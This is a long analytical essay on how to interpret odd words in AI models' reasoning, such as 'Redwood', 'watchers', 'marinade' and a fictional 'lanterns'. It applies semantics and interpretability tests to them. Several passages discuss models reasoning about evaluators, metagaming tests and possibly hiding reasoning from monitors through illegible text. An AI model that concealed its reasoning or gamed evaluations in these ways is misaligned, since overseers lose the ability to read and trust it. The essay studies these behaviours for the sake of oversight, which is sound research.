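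*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses made-up nouns such as "glempkit", which are closer to the case of an odd word. Across 60 sentence pairs, the context presents the noun either as a container or as its contents. The experiment compares the models' preferences with those of two native speakers. The models must infer the noun's meaning from the context, whereas GPT-5 probably learned its use of "Redwood" in training.

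The "and so" test works only if surprisal reflects a broken link between clauses. *When Context Misleads* (2026) offers some evidence that it does, using Dutch texts in which "again" either fit or didn't fit what came before. The surprisal of the word after "again" differed significantly between the two cases in every Dutch-only model.

*LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (2024) gave models a text that used "Barcelona" for the city, its football team and its citizens at once, and reported that they failed to separate the three. The examples were hand-picked and the models are now old. The experiment also tested only whether models could identify the referents, while the zeugma test depends on whether they find the sentence odd.

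The penalty in the table above, a contradiction test based on surprisal, and any use of these tests on a word like "Redwood" are therefore still proposals. All three would require access to the checkpoint that wrote the transcripts. Outsiders who can't see its probabilities could ask the model which of two sentences sounds more natural, but in the grammar experiments described earlier, such answers agreed only weakly with a model's own probabilities.

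### Three readings of "Redwood"

On the first reading, "Redwood" is the name of Redwood Research, and the model is often wrong about who is testing it. This is how METR understood GPT-5. On another, the name has become a general word for safety testing. The remaining possibility is that the word has several related senses, such as the organisation, a kind of test and particular remembered tasks. The readings make different predictions:

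| What to check | Misused name | General word | Several related senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details near the word | Fit Redwood Research, whoever runs the test | Fit whoever or whatever does the testing | Fit an organisation in some passages and a test in others |
| A prompt that names METR as the tester | The model switches to "METR" | It may still call METR "Redwood" | It says "METR" for the organisation but may keep "Redwood" for the test |
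| "Redwood took three hours" | Odd | Natural | Natural |
| "Redwood took three hours and may publish the results" | Odd | Natural | Odd, although each half is natural |
| How labellers sort the passages | Nearly all under one organisation | Many fall between categories | Most fall clearly into one category |

A place name makes a good control word for the zeugma sentence. *Advances in the Logical Representation of Lexical Semantics* (2013) marks "Liverpool is a large city and voted Labour" as acceptable and "Liverpool is a large city and won the cup" as unacceptable. A name with several related senses can pass the test for one pair of senses and fail it for another, so the analyst should test each pair separately.

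Like "dog", "Redwood" could also have a narrow sense, the organisation, and a broad one, any safety tester. To check, the analyst could compare the model's surprisal on "This is a Redwood test, but Redwood isn't running it" with its surprisal on "This is a METR test, but METR isn't running it". If the first sentence is much less surprising, "Redwood" probably has both senses. The result would be clearer if "METR" has no broad use in the same transcripts.

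The nineteenth-century linguist Hermann Paul offers another check. As Geeraerts presents it, a new meaning is established once people understand it without help from the context. If the model continues "Redwood" with text about testing even in a neutral passage, the broad sense is probably established. If it does so only after the prompt mentions an evaluation, the context may be supplying that meaning.

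The range of uses in the OpenAI post fits either a general word or a word with several related senses. A misused name is the least likely of the three to explain every use, because the word appears so often and in such varied ways. The most plausible explanation may be that the name has spread to other testers while also keeping its original use, which only the contradiction test is well suited to detect.

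### Claims that hold wherever the boundary lies

If "Redwood" is a general word, it is probably also vague. It may clearly cover Apollo Research, but it is less clear whether it covers a developer's own safety team or a scoring program. Supervaluation, which the philosopher Kit Fine applied to vagueness in the 1970s, extends Field's rule for "mass" to every acceptable way of drawing the word's boundary. A sentence is true if it is true on all of these boundaries, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

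Suppose the cutoff for calling a man tall can acceptably be set anywhere from 175 to 185 cm. "He is tall" is then true of a man of 190 cm, false of a man of 170 cm, and neither true nor false of a man of 180 cm. "He is tall or he is not tall" is still true of the man of 180 cm, because it is true wherever the cutoff is set.

The rule also blocks a well-known paradox. If a man who isn't bald can always lose one hair without becoming bald, he can lose all his hair and never be bald. Under supervaluation, the premise is false because, wherever the boundary lies, losing one particular hair makes him bald, though which hair depends on the boundary.

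Now suppose a model writes "Redwood may check this". Three boundaries seem acceptable:

- **Narrow:** outside organisations that test models for safety
- **Middle:** any person or team that tests models for safety
- **Broad:** anything that evaluates a model's output, including a program

| What may really check the work | Narrow | Middle | Broad | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | True | True | True | True |
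| Only the developer's safety team | False | True | True | Neither |
| Only a scoring program | False | False | True | Neither |
| Nothing | False | False | False | False |

Each possible boundary for "Redwood" includes only evaluators of some kind, so "Redwood may check this" implies "some evaluator may check this" whichever boundary is right. This also holds if the word is just the name of Redwood Research, which is an evaluator too. The analyst can therefore safely paraphrase it that way before deciding between the readings.

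"Redwood Research may check this" is not a safe paraphrase of the model's sentence. If only Apollo Research may check the work, the model's sentence is true whichever of the three boundaries we use, but the paraphrase is false.

Negative sentences work the other way round. On the narrow boundary, "Redwood won't check this" rules out only outside organisations, so it doesn't imply that no evaluator will check. If the word might still be just a name, the only safe conclusion is that Redwood Research won't check. A reader who replaced "Redwood" with "some evaluator" everywhere could wrongly conclude that the model thought nobody was watching.

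The analyst has to decide which boundaries are acceptable by looking at how the model actually uses the word. If the model clearly calls a scoring program "Redwood" in several passages, the narrow and middle boundaries are no longer acceptable. There may be no exact point at which this happens, so "acceptable" is itself somewhat vague.

### Sharp but unknown boundaries

Timothy Williamson is the best-known defender of the rival view, that vague words have exact boundaries nobody can know. On this view, the loss of one particular hair makes a man bald, and "he is tall" is either true or false of the man who is 180 cm tall.

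This view avoids an awkward result of supervaluation, on which "there is a hair whose loss made him bald" is true although it isn't true of any particular hair. But it is hard to believe that anything could fix such an exact boundary. Williamson answers that people's overall use of a word fixes it, in a way too complex for anyone to trace. If people had used the word slightly differently, the boundary would have been elsewhere, so a correct guess about a borderline case would be right only by luck.

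Although a language model's parameters are fixed and can be measured, an analyst looking for the boundary of a vague word will probably find a smooth curve. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* describes a model of "tall" in which the minimum height varies around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The chance that a man counts as tall is then 16% at 175 cm, 50% at 180 cm and 84% at 185 cm.

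In a similar experiment, researchers could describe evaluators that are less and less like a safety organisation and record how often the model calls them "Redwood". The point at which the model uses the word half the time would reflect its habits and might move with the wording of the prompt, so Williamson wouldn't have to accept it as the word's true boundary.

The same paraphrases qualify under both views, as long as the unknown boundary is one of the acceptable ones. The views differ over borderline claims. Suppose a model makes 100 claims about "Redwood", of which 60 are true on every acceptable boundary, 25 are false on every one, and 15 depend on the boundary. Exactly 60 of the claims are true on supervaluation, while on Williamson's view the number is between 60 and 75 and nobody can find out what it is.

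## When the word is a habit of style or filler

A word can become common in a model's text without any change in what the model is writing about. The model may have picked up a new way of referring to familiar things, or it may be writing filler. These cases should be judged differently because only a stylistic word can refer to something.

### Goblins in GPT-5

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains in unusual detail how a stylistic habit arose. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% and use of "gremlin" rose 52%, mostly in metaphors.

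When the habit grew with GPT-5.4, researchers found that most of it came from one setting. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as common per response there as elsewhere:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

The researchers then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the outputs with those words. This figure doesn't measure how much higher the scores were.

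The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples generated without that personality's instructions. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. Training rewards playful answers, some of which happen to contain "goblin", so the model uses the word more. Developers then reuse some of its outputs as training examples, which strengthens the habit. GPT-5.5's training examples contained many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin", and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality.

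The search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as habits of the same kind, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Counting every "frog" would have mixed the habit with ordinary questions about amphibians, and deleting every example that contained the word would have removed mostly normal text. So even an audit of style has to separate a word's habitual uses from its legitimate ones.

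### A metaphor can still refer

If a model tells a programmer that there is "a little goblin in your code", the phrase refers to a bug. The reward may explain why the model wrote "goblin" instead of "bug", but the programmer can still ask which goblin it means and get an answer, such as the missing bracket on line 40. These invented sentences show the range:

| Sentence | What "goblin" refers to |
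|---|---|
| "There's a little goblin in your code" | A bug |
| "The goblin eating your disk space is this log" | A file |
| "A goblin guards the bridge", in a story | A character |
| "Sort the list goblin goblin and return it" | Nothing |

The first two don't require a new sense of "goblin". They work because the reader knows that goblins are small and cause trouble.

An analyst can separate a change of style from a change of subject by counting every reference to the same kind of thing, whatever word the model uses. Suppose a sample from early in training contains 100 references to whoever checks the work, and 5 of them use "watchers". If a later sample of the same size also has 100 references but 40 use "watchers", the word is eight times as common, but only the model's style has changed because it refers to checkers just as often as before. If the later sample has 800 references and 40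 use "watchers", the word's share is still 5%, and the change is in subject because the model refers to checkers more often.

### Explanations of "disclaim", "illusions" and "marinade"

It is much less clear whether some of o3's other words refer to anything. One passage of its reasoning includes the string "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". OpenAI's post on metagaming treats "watchers" and "scoreboard" as terms for oversight, but describes "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows" as words sometimes seen in degenerate reasoning. METR couldn't determine what "marinade" meant in GPT-5's reasoning.

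*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible causes of such text and what one would expect to see under each.

| Cause | What the odd words would be | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| New language | A more efficient way to reason | Removing them greatly reduces performance |
| Accident | A by-product that training happened to reinforce | Removing them has little or no effect |
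| Context refresh | Padding that breaks up repetitive reasoning | They come in large chunks, and removing them does some harm |
| Concealment | A way to hide reasoning from people | They are more common where people are likely to check |
| Drift | The result of a random walk away from English | Training against them costs nothing |
| Conflicting habits | A clash between two learned procedures | They appear mostly on unusual questions |

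The causes can combine. For example, a word might begin as an accident and later prove useful as padding.

There is some evidence that o3 does not use "marinade" to hide something from overseers. The word was 8,344 times as common in o3's reasoning as in ordinary text when the model was answering science questions, and 6,943 times as common in alignment tests. If o3 were using it for concealment, we would expect the alignment tests to have the higher figure.

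How the strings end gives some support to the view that they are padding. In one transcript, o3 repeated "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, wrote "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back", and then reasoned more clearly. 1a3orn compares this to a person stuck on a problem who goes for a walk. The forum user who put odd words into a prompt for o3 also suggested that the words were padding. If they are, it shouldn't matter much which words the model repeats.

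The **accident** view relies on how crudely reinforcement learning assigns credit. Suppose a model attempts a task eight times and succeeds in four. Training makes the text of the successful attempts more likely and the text of the failed ones less likely. If "illusions" appears in three successes and one failure, training will tend to favour it even if it contributed nothing. But over many tasks, chance should count against the word about as often as for it. A lasting habit probably needs other support, such as the reuse of outputs that helped to spread "goblins".

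In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Caleb Biddulph argues that such text is left over from training, which can preserve patterns that once accompanied high reward but serve no purpose for the model. In one of his examples, a model approves or denies loans under a hidden rule, such as approving anyone who mentions being Canadian. A remark about the applicant's finances might happen to precede several rewarded approvals and persist after the model has learned to approve Canadians without it.

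Arun Jose, who studied illegible reasoning in several models, uses "vestigial" slightly differently from Biddulph. In a comment on 1a3orn's post, he suggests that the odd words aren't part of the reasoning but still help, perhaps by triggering further steps of computation. He would expect removing them to make performance somewhat worse, whereas removing vestigial words in Biddulph's sense would not.

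Schoen agrees that repeated strings are probably useless, but he rejects the idea that these words are useless every time they appear. He thinks some have loose meanings that vary by context. For example, he thinks o3 uses "Myself" fairly consistently for the voice that writes its reasoning, and not for "ChatGPT", which gives the answer. The published excerpts don't settle this. In one, the model writes "Myself (analysis channel)", which fits his reading, but a little later it writes "Myself as ChatGPT", which conflicts with it.

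### Whether safety training caused the repetition

Schoen also claims that safety training produced most of o3's repetition. In transcripts produced between its capabilities training and its safety training, he found strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" far less often than in the released model, although "Myself" and "Redwood" were already common. This surprised him because he had understood that safety training had little effect on the reasoning's legibility. The safety training included fine-tuning on examples of reasoning, so it could have affected the text directly.

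The commenter nostalgebraist agreed that the repeated strings probably do nothing, but found even the earlier transcripts much harder to read than any other model's. Schoen takes o3 as evidence that this kind of training makes words drift in meaning unless developers prevent it. Nostalgebraist replied that this is hard to test, because someone can always explain a legible model by supposing that its developers prevented the drift. Another participant pointed out that GPT-5 isn't an independent case, since OpenAI may have trained it partly on o3's reasoning.

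There is some evidence from outside OpenAI. According to a Meta report on a coding model, which Schoen quotes in the comments on 1a3orn's post, gibberish can increase during reinforcement learning when some successful attempts contain it. This shows that training can reinforce meaningless text, but not that a word such as "watchers" will change its meaning.

If Schoen is right about safety training, "illusions" might be filler in most of the released model's uses but have meant something earlier. In an early passage that Schoen quotes in the discussion of *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*, the model is considering whether a test could tell a cunning model from an incompetent one. It writes "But overshadow parted illusions", followed by a colon and the observation that a typical model would score highly. The phrase could mean "there is a flaw in that argument", or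 it could be filler, because "But" and the sentence after the colon express the objection without it. Schoen compares turning such reasoning into a single coherent story to reading tea leaves.

### Illegible reasoning in other models

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) tested whether models make use of text that people can't follow. He gave 14 models difficult science questions and had GPT-4o rate how illegible their reasoning was. Ten of the models had been trained to reason at length, including DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, QwQ, and six versions of Claude.

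The average scores were 4.59 for R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1 and 3.78 for QwQ. These models sometimes mixed random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. The Claude models were more legible. DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was trained from, almost never wrote illegible text, so Jose suspected that reinforcement learning was the cause.

He then cut QwQ's reasoning where it became illegible and asked another copy of the model to answer immediately from the legible part. Accuracy fell by 53%. Jose's forum post gives the result as a 36% increase in wrong answers. The two figures would roughly agree if QwQ had answered about 40% of questions correctly before the cut. Out of 100 questions, right answers would then fall from 40 to 19, or about 53%, and wrong answers would rise from 60 to 81, or about 35%.

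This is weak evidence that the illegible words themselves helped. The cut removed everything after the first illegible stretch, including any legible reasoning that followed, and gave the model no chance to make up for it. Cutting equally long stretches from legible transcripts would show how much of the loss came from having less text. When Jose let the model continue after the cut, it often wrote at least as much again.

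He also drew 100 answers per question from QwQ and found an average correlation of only 0.061 between the legibility of the reasoning and the correctness of the answer. So even if the illegible text was useful, there is no sign that it worked better than ordinary English.

A more serious objection concerns R1. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (Nostalgebraist, 2026) repeated that part of the study with Jose's code but ran the model through a different company. Both companies apparently stored the model at the same reduced precision.

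| | Original run (Targon) | Repeat run (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No transcript in the repeat run scored above 5. On the questions where the original reasoning was least legible, 78% of answers were incorrect in the original run and 48% in the repeat. The most likely explanation is that the first company had set the model up badly, so it sometimes produced nearly random words.

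Jose found this convincing and conceded that his paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. He added that the grader had sometimes given high scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. He still thinks the results suggest that models make some use of illegible text, and that the setup probably matters less for the Qwen models, though he isn't confident about that.

Even the results that held up provide little evidence about "marinade", because random words in a transcript from R1 or QwQ are a different phenomenon from one word that o3 uses thousands of times more often than people do. The episode does suggest an easy precaution with open models, which is to check that an odd word still appears when a different company runs the model.

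### Why an effect on the answer does not show meaning

A string of dots can make a model more accurate. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) had two large open models answer questions without written reasoning, and put meaningless text between the question and the answer. This raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%. A third model, Kimi K2.5, also benefited from dots it wrote itself after seeing examples. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* reports a smaller gain for Claude Opus 4.5 on mathematics problems, from 45% to 51%, with filler such as "1 2 3".

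The model works on the answer while it processes the dots. When it had to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, Brauer and colleagues could read both numbers, and often their sum, from the activations at the dots. They also took pairs of equation problems that differed in an intermediate value, and replaced the stored results of processing the dots in one problem with those from the other. The other problem's answer rose from about 236th to 15th place among the model's predictions. The model's answer changed in 34.7% of cases, and in 6.4% it became the other problem's answer.

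Those dots carry specific information and affect the answer, but a dot still doesn't mean 74 or 6. It also doesn't seem to work like a role term with the constant sense "the value the model is working on", because counting from one or reciting the alphabet worked about as well as dots. The model seems to use the positions as working space, and it doesn't much matter which symbols fill them. By contrast, if a writer replaced the role term "the referee" with "the alphabet", readers would lose track of who was meant.

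This suggests testing a string of "illusions" and "marinade" by replacing it with the same number of dots. If accuracy doesn't change, the words were probably acting as working space or doing nothing. The deletion method described earlier can't show this because it removes the space along with the words.

The reverse result is harder to interpret, because the choice of filler can matter for reasons unrelated to meaning. In Brauer and colleagues' experiments, scrambled numbers and letters helped less than ordered ones. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a multiplication task in which most kinds of filler severely harmed accuracy. When at least a quarter of the filler was animal names, the model stopped giving short answers like those it had been shown and produced extremely long outputs. The animal names affected the output even though they didn't refer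 to anything in the problem.

### Signs that a word is filler

No single test shows that a word is filler, but several results together can make a strong case.

| Check | Filler | A word with a sense |
|---|---|---|
| Ask labellers who know the full task | Mostly "nothing" | They name something, and usually agree |
| See where it occurs | Almost anywhere, often in repeated strings | Mostly where the proposed gloss makes sense |
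| Swap it with another suspected filler word | The model's predictions hardly change | They change noticeably |
| Replace it with the best available gloss | No better than a neutral word | Clearly better |
| Replace it with dots | Accuracy and behaviour stay about the same | The model loses a particular piece of information |

Each of these checks can mislead. "Marinade" appears at similar rates in science questions and alignment tests, which fits filler, but a general word such as "requirement" might also be common in both. The glosses tried can all do badly because nobody has thought of the right one. And, as with METR's reading of "marinade", being unable to tell what a word means doesn't show that it means nothing.

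Ordinary fillers from the same transcripts make good controls. An analyst could run all five checks on "hmm" and "well", as in "well, let's see", and on a meaningful word such as "tests". If the results don't distinguish "hmm" from "tests", the checks won't show whether "marinade" is filler or a meaningful word.

### Words that refer only occasionally

A word can be filler in most of its occurrences and refer to something in the rest. For example, o3 sometimes uses "disclaim" as an ordinary verb. In a transcript from before safety training, the model predicts that ChatGPT, if asked whether it is being tested, "might disclaim and say cannot know". The meaning is clear here, so it would be wrong to call this use filler because of the repeated strings.

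A word can also carry meaning inside a string that looks meaningless. One of o3's transcripts contains "Provide disclaim disclaim watchers". Jose notes that a monitor could still flag this passage if it were told that "watchers" refers to human overseers elsewhere. Deleting illegible text before anyone read it would remove "watchers" too. But a familiar word in a meaningless string may also be meaningless, so the passage deserves a closer look without proving that the model was thinking about oversight.

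When a word occurs mostly in repeated strings, a random sample can easily miss its few uses in ordinary sentences. Suppose "disclaim" occurs 1,000 times, with 970 occurrences in 40 repeated strings and 30 in ordinary sentences. If the analyst counts each repeated string once, only 70 items remain, few enough to read in full.

The analyst should also limit the conclusion to the kind of passage examined, for example "filler in repeated strings, an ordinary verb in full sentences". Before anyone deletes the word from transcripts or ignores it in monitoring, it is worth searching for uses outside the repeated strings and near words such as "grader" and "test", where a missed reference would matter most.

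## One word taken through every step to a verdict

The word "lanterns" in this section is a fictional example, and so are all the numbers given for it.

An open model writes "lanterns" 300 times in its reasoning across five tasks. In a coding task it writes "the lanterns only count the last file", and in a game set in a harbour it writes "the lanterns pass at midnight". An analyst has the transcripts, the checkpoint that produced them and the set-up of every task. The analyst merges near-identical passages, which removes 120 occurrences and leaves 180. Most of the removed occurrences come from strings such as "lanterns drift lanterns lanterns".

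Two labellers read the 180 passages. The analyst groups the vectors and tests two glosses, "graders" for the larger group and "guards" for the smaller one. For the glosses, the table shows how much more the wrong one changes the model's predictions than the right one does.

| Result | "lanterns" | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers' agreement (kappa) | 0.78 | 0.88 for "reviewers" |
| Groups found | 130 and 50 | Nearly the same split in 20 of 24 versions of the analysis |
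| Silhouette score of the two groups | 0.31 | 0.24 for the highest of 19 single-sense control words |
| Separation between the two uses within the harbour game | 0.19 | 0.12 on average for control words in the same passages |
| Penalty for the wrong gloss, larger group | 0.38 nats | 0.25 nats for "reviewers" |
| Penalty for the wrong gloss, smaller group | 0.13 nats | 0.09 nats for "reviewers" |

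The labellers disagree on 20 passages. In each, one labeller wrote "cannot tell", so one never chose scoring where the other chose guards.

"Lanterns" has the highest silhouette score of the 20 words, which is just enough to be significant at the 5% level. The same procedure misses the split in 5 of 20 control words with two senses.

The harbour game is the only task with many examples of both uses, 20 about scoring and 28 about guards, so differences between tasks can't explain the separation within it. The control words account for 0.12 of the 0.19, which leaves 0.07. The analyst sorts the passages by the labellers' readings for this comparison, because the algorithm forms its groups by separating the "lanterns" vectors.

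The penalty for the wrong gloss, minus the penalty for "reviewers", is 0.13 nats in the larger group (95% interval 0.08 to 0.18) and 0.04 nats in the smaller group (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10). "Graders" therefore looks like a good gloss for the larger group, but "guards" may not be a good one for the smaller.

### The larger group is a role term

Both labellers read 118 of the 130 passages in the larger group as being about whatever scores the run. The other 12 are undecided. The scorer differs from task to task:

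| Task | What scores the run |
|---|---|
| Coding | A set of hidden tests |
| Translation | Another language model |
| Summarising reports | Three human raters |
| Quiz | A script that compares answers with a key |
| Harbour game | A program that reads the final state of the game |

"Lanterns" could still be the name of one scorer, such as the hidden tests, that the model wrongly expects to find everywhere. To check, the analyst reruns the coding task with human raters in place of the tests and says so in the prompt. The model uses "lanterns" about as often as before, but now writes that they "may skim the long functions". Labellers who don't know about the change read 46 of 50 new uses as being about people. If the word named the tests, the model would probably have stopped using it or kept the old details, so "lanterns" is better explained as a role term.

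In nine quiz passages, the model writes as if people were reading its answers, but only the script reads them. The analyst records the script as the referent and notes the model's mistake, which may explain why its answers are so polite.

### The smaller group holds two things

The clustering puts 50 occurrences together, but "guards" hardly fits them better than "graders" does. The labellers' readings suggest that this is because only some of the passages clearly refer to guards. The labellers agree that 28 passages refer to guards who patrol the harbour at night. They agree on only 12 of the other 22, and they label each of those 12 either "nothing" or "cannot tell".

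Of those 22 passages, 16 are repeated strings and 6 are ordinary sentences. The analyst separates the two groups before further testing, then deletes the word and measures how much the model's predictions for the following text change. Deleting one "lanterns" from a string of six would prove little, because the other five would remain, so the analyst deletes the whole string. For comparison, they also delete nearby text of the same length.

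| Passages | Effect of deleting "lanterns" | Effect of deleting other material |
|---|---|---|
| 28 about guards | 0.41 nats | 0.12 nats |
| 16 repeated strings | 0.11 nats | 0.12 nats |
| 6 ordinary sentences | 0.26 nats | 0.12 nats |

The word has an effect in the passages about guards but no detectable effect in the strings. The model also solves about as many tasks without the strings (60%) as with them (61%), so there is no sign that it uses them as working space. The word has an effect in the six ordinary sentences, but neither gloss fits, so those passages remain undecided.

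The glosses also do better once the analyst separates the passages. In the 28 about guards, the penalty for the wrong gloss is 0.08 nats larger for "lanterns" than for "reviewers". In the other 22, it is no larger. But the analyst thought of this split only after seeing the weak result for the whole group, so they should repeat the test on new passages from the harbour game.

The clustering probably missed the strings because they are rare. They make up 9% of the 180 occurrences, and when the analyst mixes two senses of "match" in that proportion, the procedure finds the rarer sense in only 3 of 20 trials.

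### Combining results that conflict

Settling the smaller group by counting results would be a mistake. Three of the four comparisons with control words clearly favour two senses, so a majority count would approve "guards" for all 50 passages, including the 16 in which the word does nothing. *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis* (2026) observes that researchers have long recommended checking whether several methods agree, mostly without a concrete rule for combining different kinds of evidence. No such rule exists for odd words either, so the analyst has to work out what each result measures and why it might differ from the others.

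Some conflicts disappear at this point. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) discusses methods that score how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. These methods often disagree only because they calculate different quantities, and the paper recommends ruling this out before calling a disagreement substantive. For "lanterns", the clustering and the deletion test don't contradict each other, because filler and guards can have similar vectors and still respond differently to deletion.

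Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish evidence of association from evidence of what happens after an intervention. The groups show that the vectors differ between two sets of passages. The gloss and deletion tests show that changing the text changes the model's predictions, on average, in the passages tested. Neither shows that the model uses this difference in vectors to tell scorers from guards, which would require exchanging activations. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers on how models work internally and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. That proportion is approximate because this was a pilot study that relied on the usual meaning of verbs such as "encodes".

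Sometimes the conflict comes from a faulty measure. The closest published case to "lanterns" is probably "wait", which many reasoning models write before they reconsider a step. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) inserted either "Wait," or "Next," after a correct step in a maths solution and compared the effects. At the last checkpoint of one training run, a language model acting as judge found revisions 15.3 percentage points more often after "Wait,", but a program that looked for changed values found no clear difference.

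Neither measure proved reliable when checked. The judge agreed poorly with human labels on a sample of these continuations (a kappa of 0.3), and a second language model confirmed only 5 of 50 changes the program had flagged. Kou and colleagues therefore called the test inconclusive. An average of the two results would have had no clear meaning.

The clustering result for "lanterns" is easier to trust because the analyst has already tried the clustering on words with known senses. They should also try the gloss test on such words. If the wrong gloss performs at least as well as the right one for the two senses of "match", the weak result for the smaller group is stronger evidence against the test than against "guards".

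### How one different result would change the verdict

**No excess over the control words.** Suppose "lanterns" had a silhouette score of 0.20, lower than several control words, and no separation remained within the harbour game. The labellers would still read some passages as about scorers and others as about guards. But a single sense, "whoever keeps watch here", would explain both, since guards keep watch inside the story and the scorer keeps watch outside it.

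The gloss test would then matter more. If "guards" still fitted the larger group much worse than "graders" did, the analyst could reasonably suspect that the clustering had missed two senses, as it does for a quarter of the two-sense controls. That suspicion would not be reasonable if a broad gloss such as "watchers" worked just as well in both groups.

**No effect of substitution.** Suppose instead that "guards" and "graders" fitted the larger group equally well after the comparison with "reviewers". The two groups would still be real, but the model's predictions would give the analyst no evidence that the glosses describe them. The only evidence for "whatever scores the run" would be the labellers' reading and the rerun with human raters. Both are decent evidence of what the passages are about, but that meaning could come entirely from the sentences around "lanterns" rather than from the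 word itself.

Deleting the word would help the analyst decide what to try next. If removing it from the larger group also had no effect, it might be filler there too, and the labellers would have got the idea of scoring from the surrounding text. If removing it had a large effect, the analyst should look for a better gloss.

**A different mix at a later checkpoint.** Suppose the analyst takes another 180 distinct passages from a later checkpoint, with the same number from each task, and the groups now contain 81 and 99 passages. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two mixes is about 0.06 bits, while chance alone would produce about 0.002 bits for two samples of this size. The mix has changed. If the glosses still pass their tests, "lanterns" keeps both uses, but a reader who sees it in a later transcript should be less confident that it refers to a scorer.

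Kou and colleagues made a similar comparison for "wait" in OLMo-3, a family of open models with published checkpoints. In a run that applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, the divergence in the word's usage reached 0.05, compared with 0.002 between random halves of the base model's uses. In another run that began reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, the divergence stayed at the level expected by chance. A later checkpoint therefore needs its own sample, even if its training looks much like the earlier one's.

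They also tested what the word indicates by giving the model partial solutions with and without an arithmetic error. In the run where usage shifted, they counted how often "wait" followed within two sentences:

| Checkpoint | After an error | After correct steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 2.4 |
| End of reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 2.9 |

One "wait" from the final model is therefore slightly stronger evidence of an error, although the model also writes the word more often when nothing is wrong. Someone who only counted occurrences might conclude from the rise that the model was making more mistakes.

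An analyst who labels the later passages with a language model could also get the direction of change wrong. Kou and colleagues had people label 60 sentences from the same two checkpoints. After weighting, their labels showed the share of sentences revising an earlier step rising from 1.3% to 15.9%. One language model's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, even though its overall agreement with the people was respectable (a kappa of 0.64). It had labeled far too many of the base model's sentences as revisions. The human sample is small, so the size of the rise is uncertain, but a good kappa on the pooled passages doesn't guarantee a reliable trend. For "lanterns", people should label at least some passages from each checkpoint, and the analyst should calculate agreement separately for each.

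### What a report of the verdict should state

**The model and checkpoint.** A name such as "lanterns-model, late in training" does not identify the exact checkpoint. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a reporting standard for software-engineering systems built on language models, calls for the exact version and the date and time of the run, because a commercial model can change while its name stays the same. For an open model, the analyst can give the saved checkpoint and say who ran it.

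The report also needs to state the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token, because changing it can greatly change how often the same checkpoint uses a word. The final OLMo-3 checkpoint in the run described above wrote "wait" 12.4 times per 1,000 tokens at a temperature of 1.0 and 76.5 times at 0.6.

The "lanterns" report should state the tasks sampled, the number of runs, the rule for merging copies, and how the analyst chose the tasks. In its work on "watchers" and "scoreboard", OpenAI openly says that it originally picked its five scenarios for technical reasons and that there is no principled reason to pool those five in particular. The "lanterns" report should likewise say that 28 passages about guards come from a single game, since five other tasks might contain no guards.

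Readers should also be able to see the passages. A comment in the discussion of *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight* recommends reading the full transcripts, because the reasoning in them often fits many incompatible explanations. If the analyst can't publish all 180 passages, all 18 undecided ones and a random 20 from each group would be more useful than the clearest examples.

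**The share each gloss covers, and the share left undecided.** For "lanterns", the shares depend heavily on whether the analyst counts copies:

| Use | Distinct passages | All occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever scores the run | 118 (66%) | 138 (46%) |
| Guards in the harbour game | 28 (16%) | 30 (10%) |
| Filler in repeated strings | 16 (9%) | 112 (37%) |
| Undecided | 18 (10%) | 20 (7%) |
| Total | 180 | 300 |

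The distinct passages give a better idea of the range of uses, but the full count better shows what a search of the transcripts for "lanterns" will typically return. More than a third of the hits will be filler, and a monitor that treated every hit as reasoning about scoring would be wrong most of the time.

**Uncertainty and analysis choices.** Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, testers should report the number of runs, a measure of statistical uncertainty and whether they tried major variations. In work on activations, such variations can change the conclusion. For *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched GPT-2 small for the parts responsible for one language task, using thousands of combinations of settings from published software. Among the 7,561 combinations that produced an answer, two chosen at random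 led to different conclusions 73.2% of the time. The most common conclusion was that the model's early layers were responsible, and the next most common was that its late layers were.

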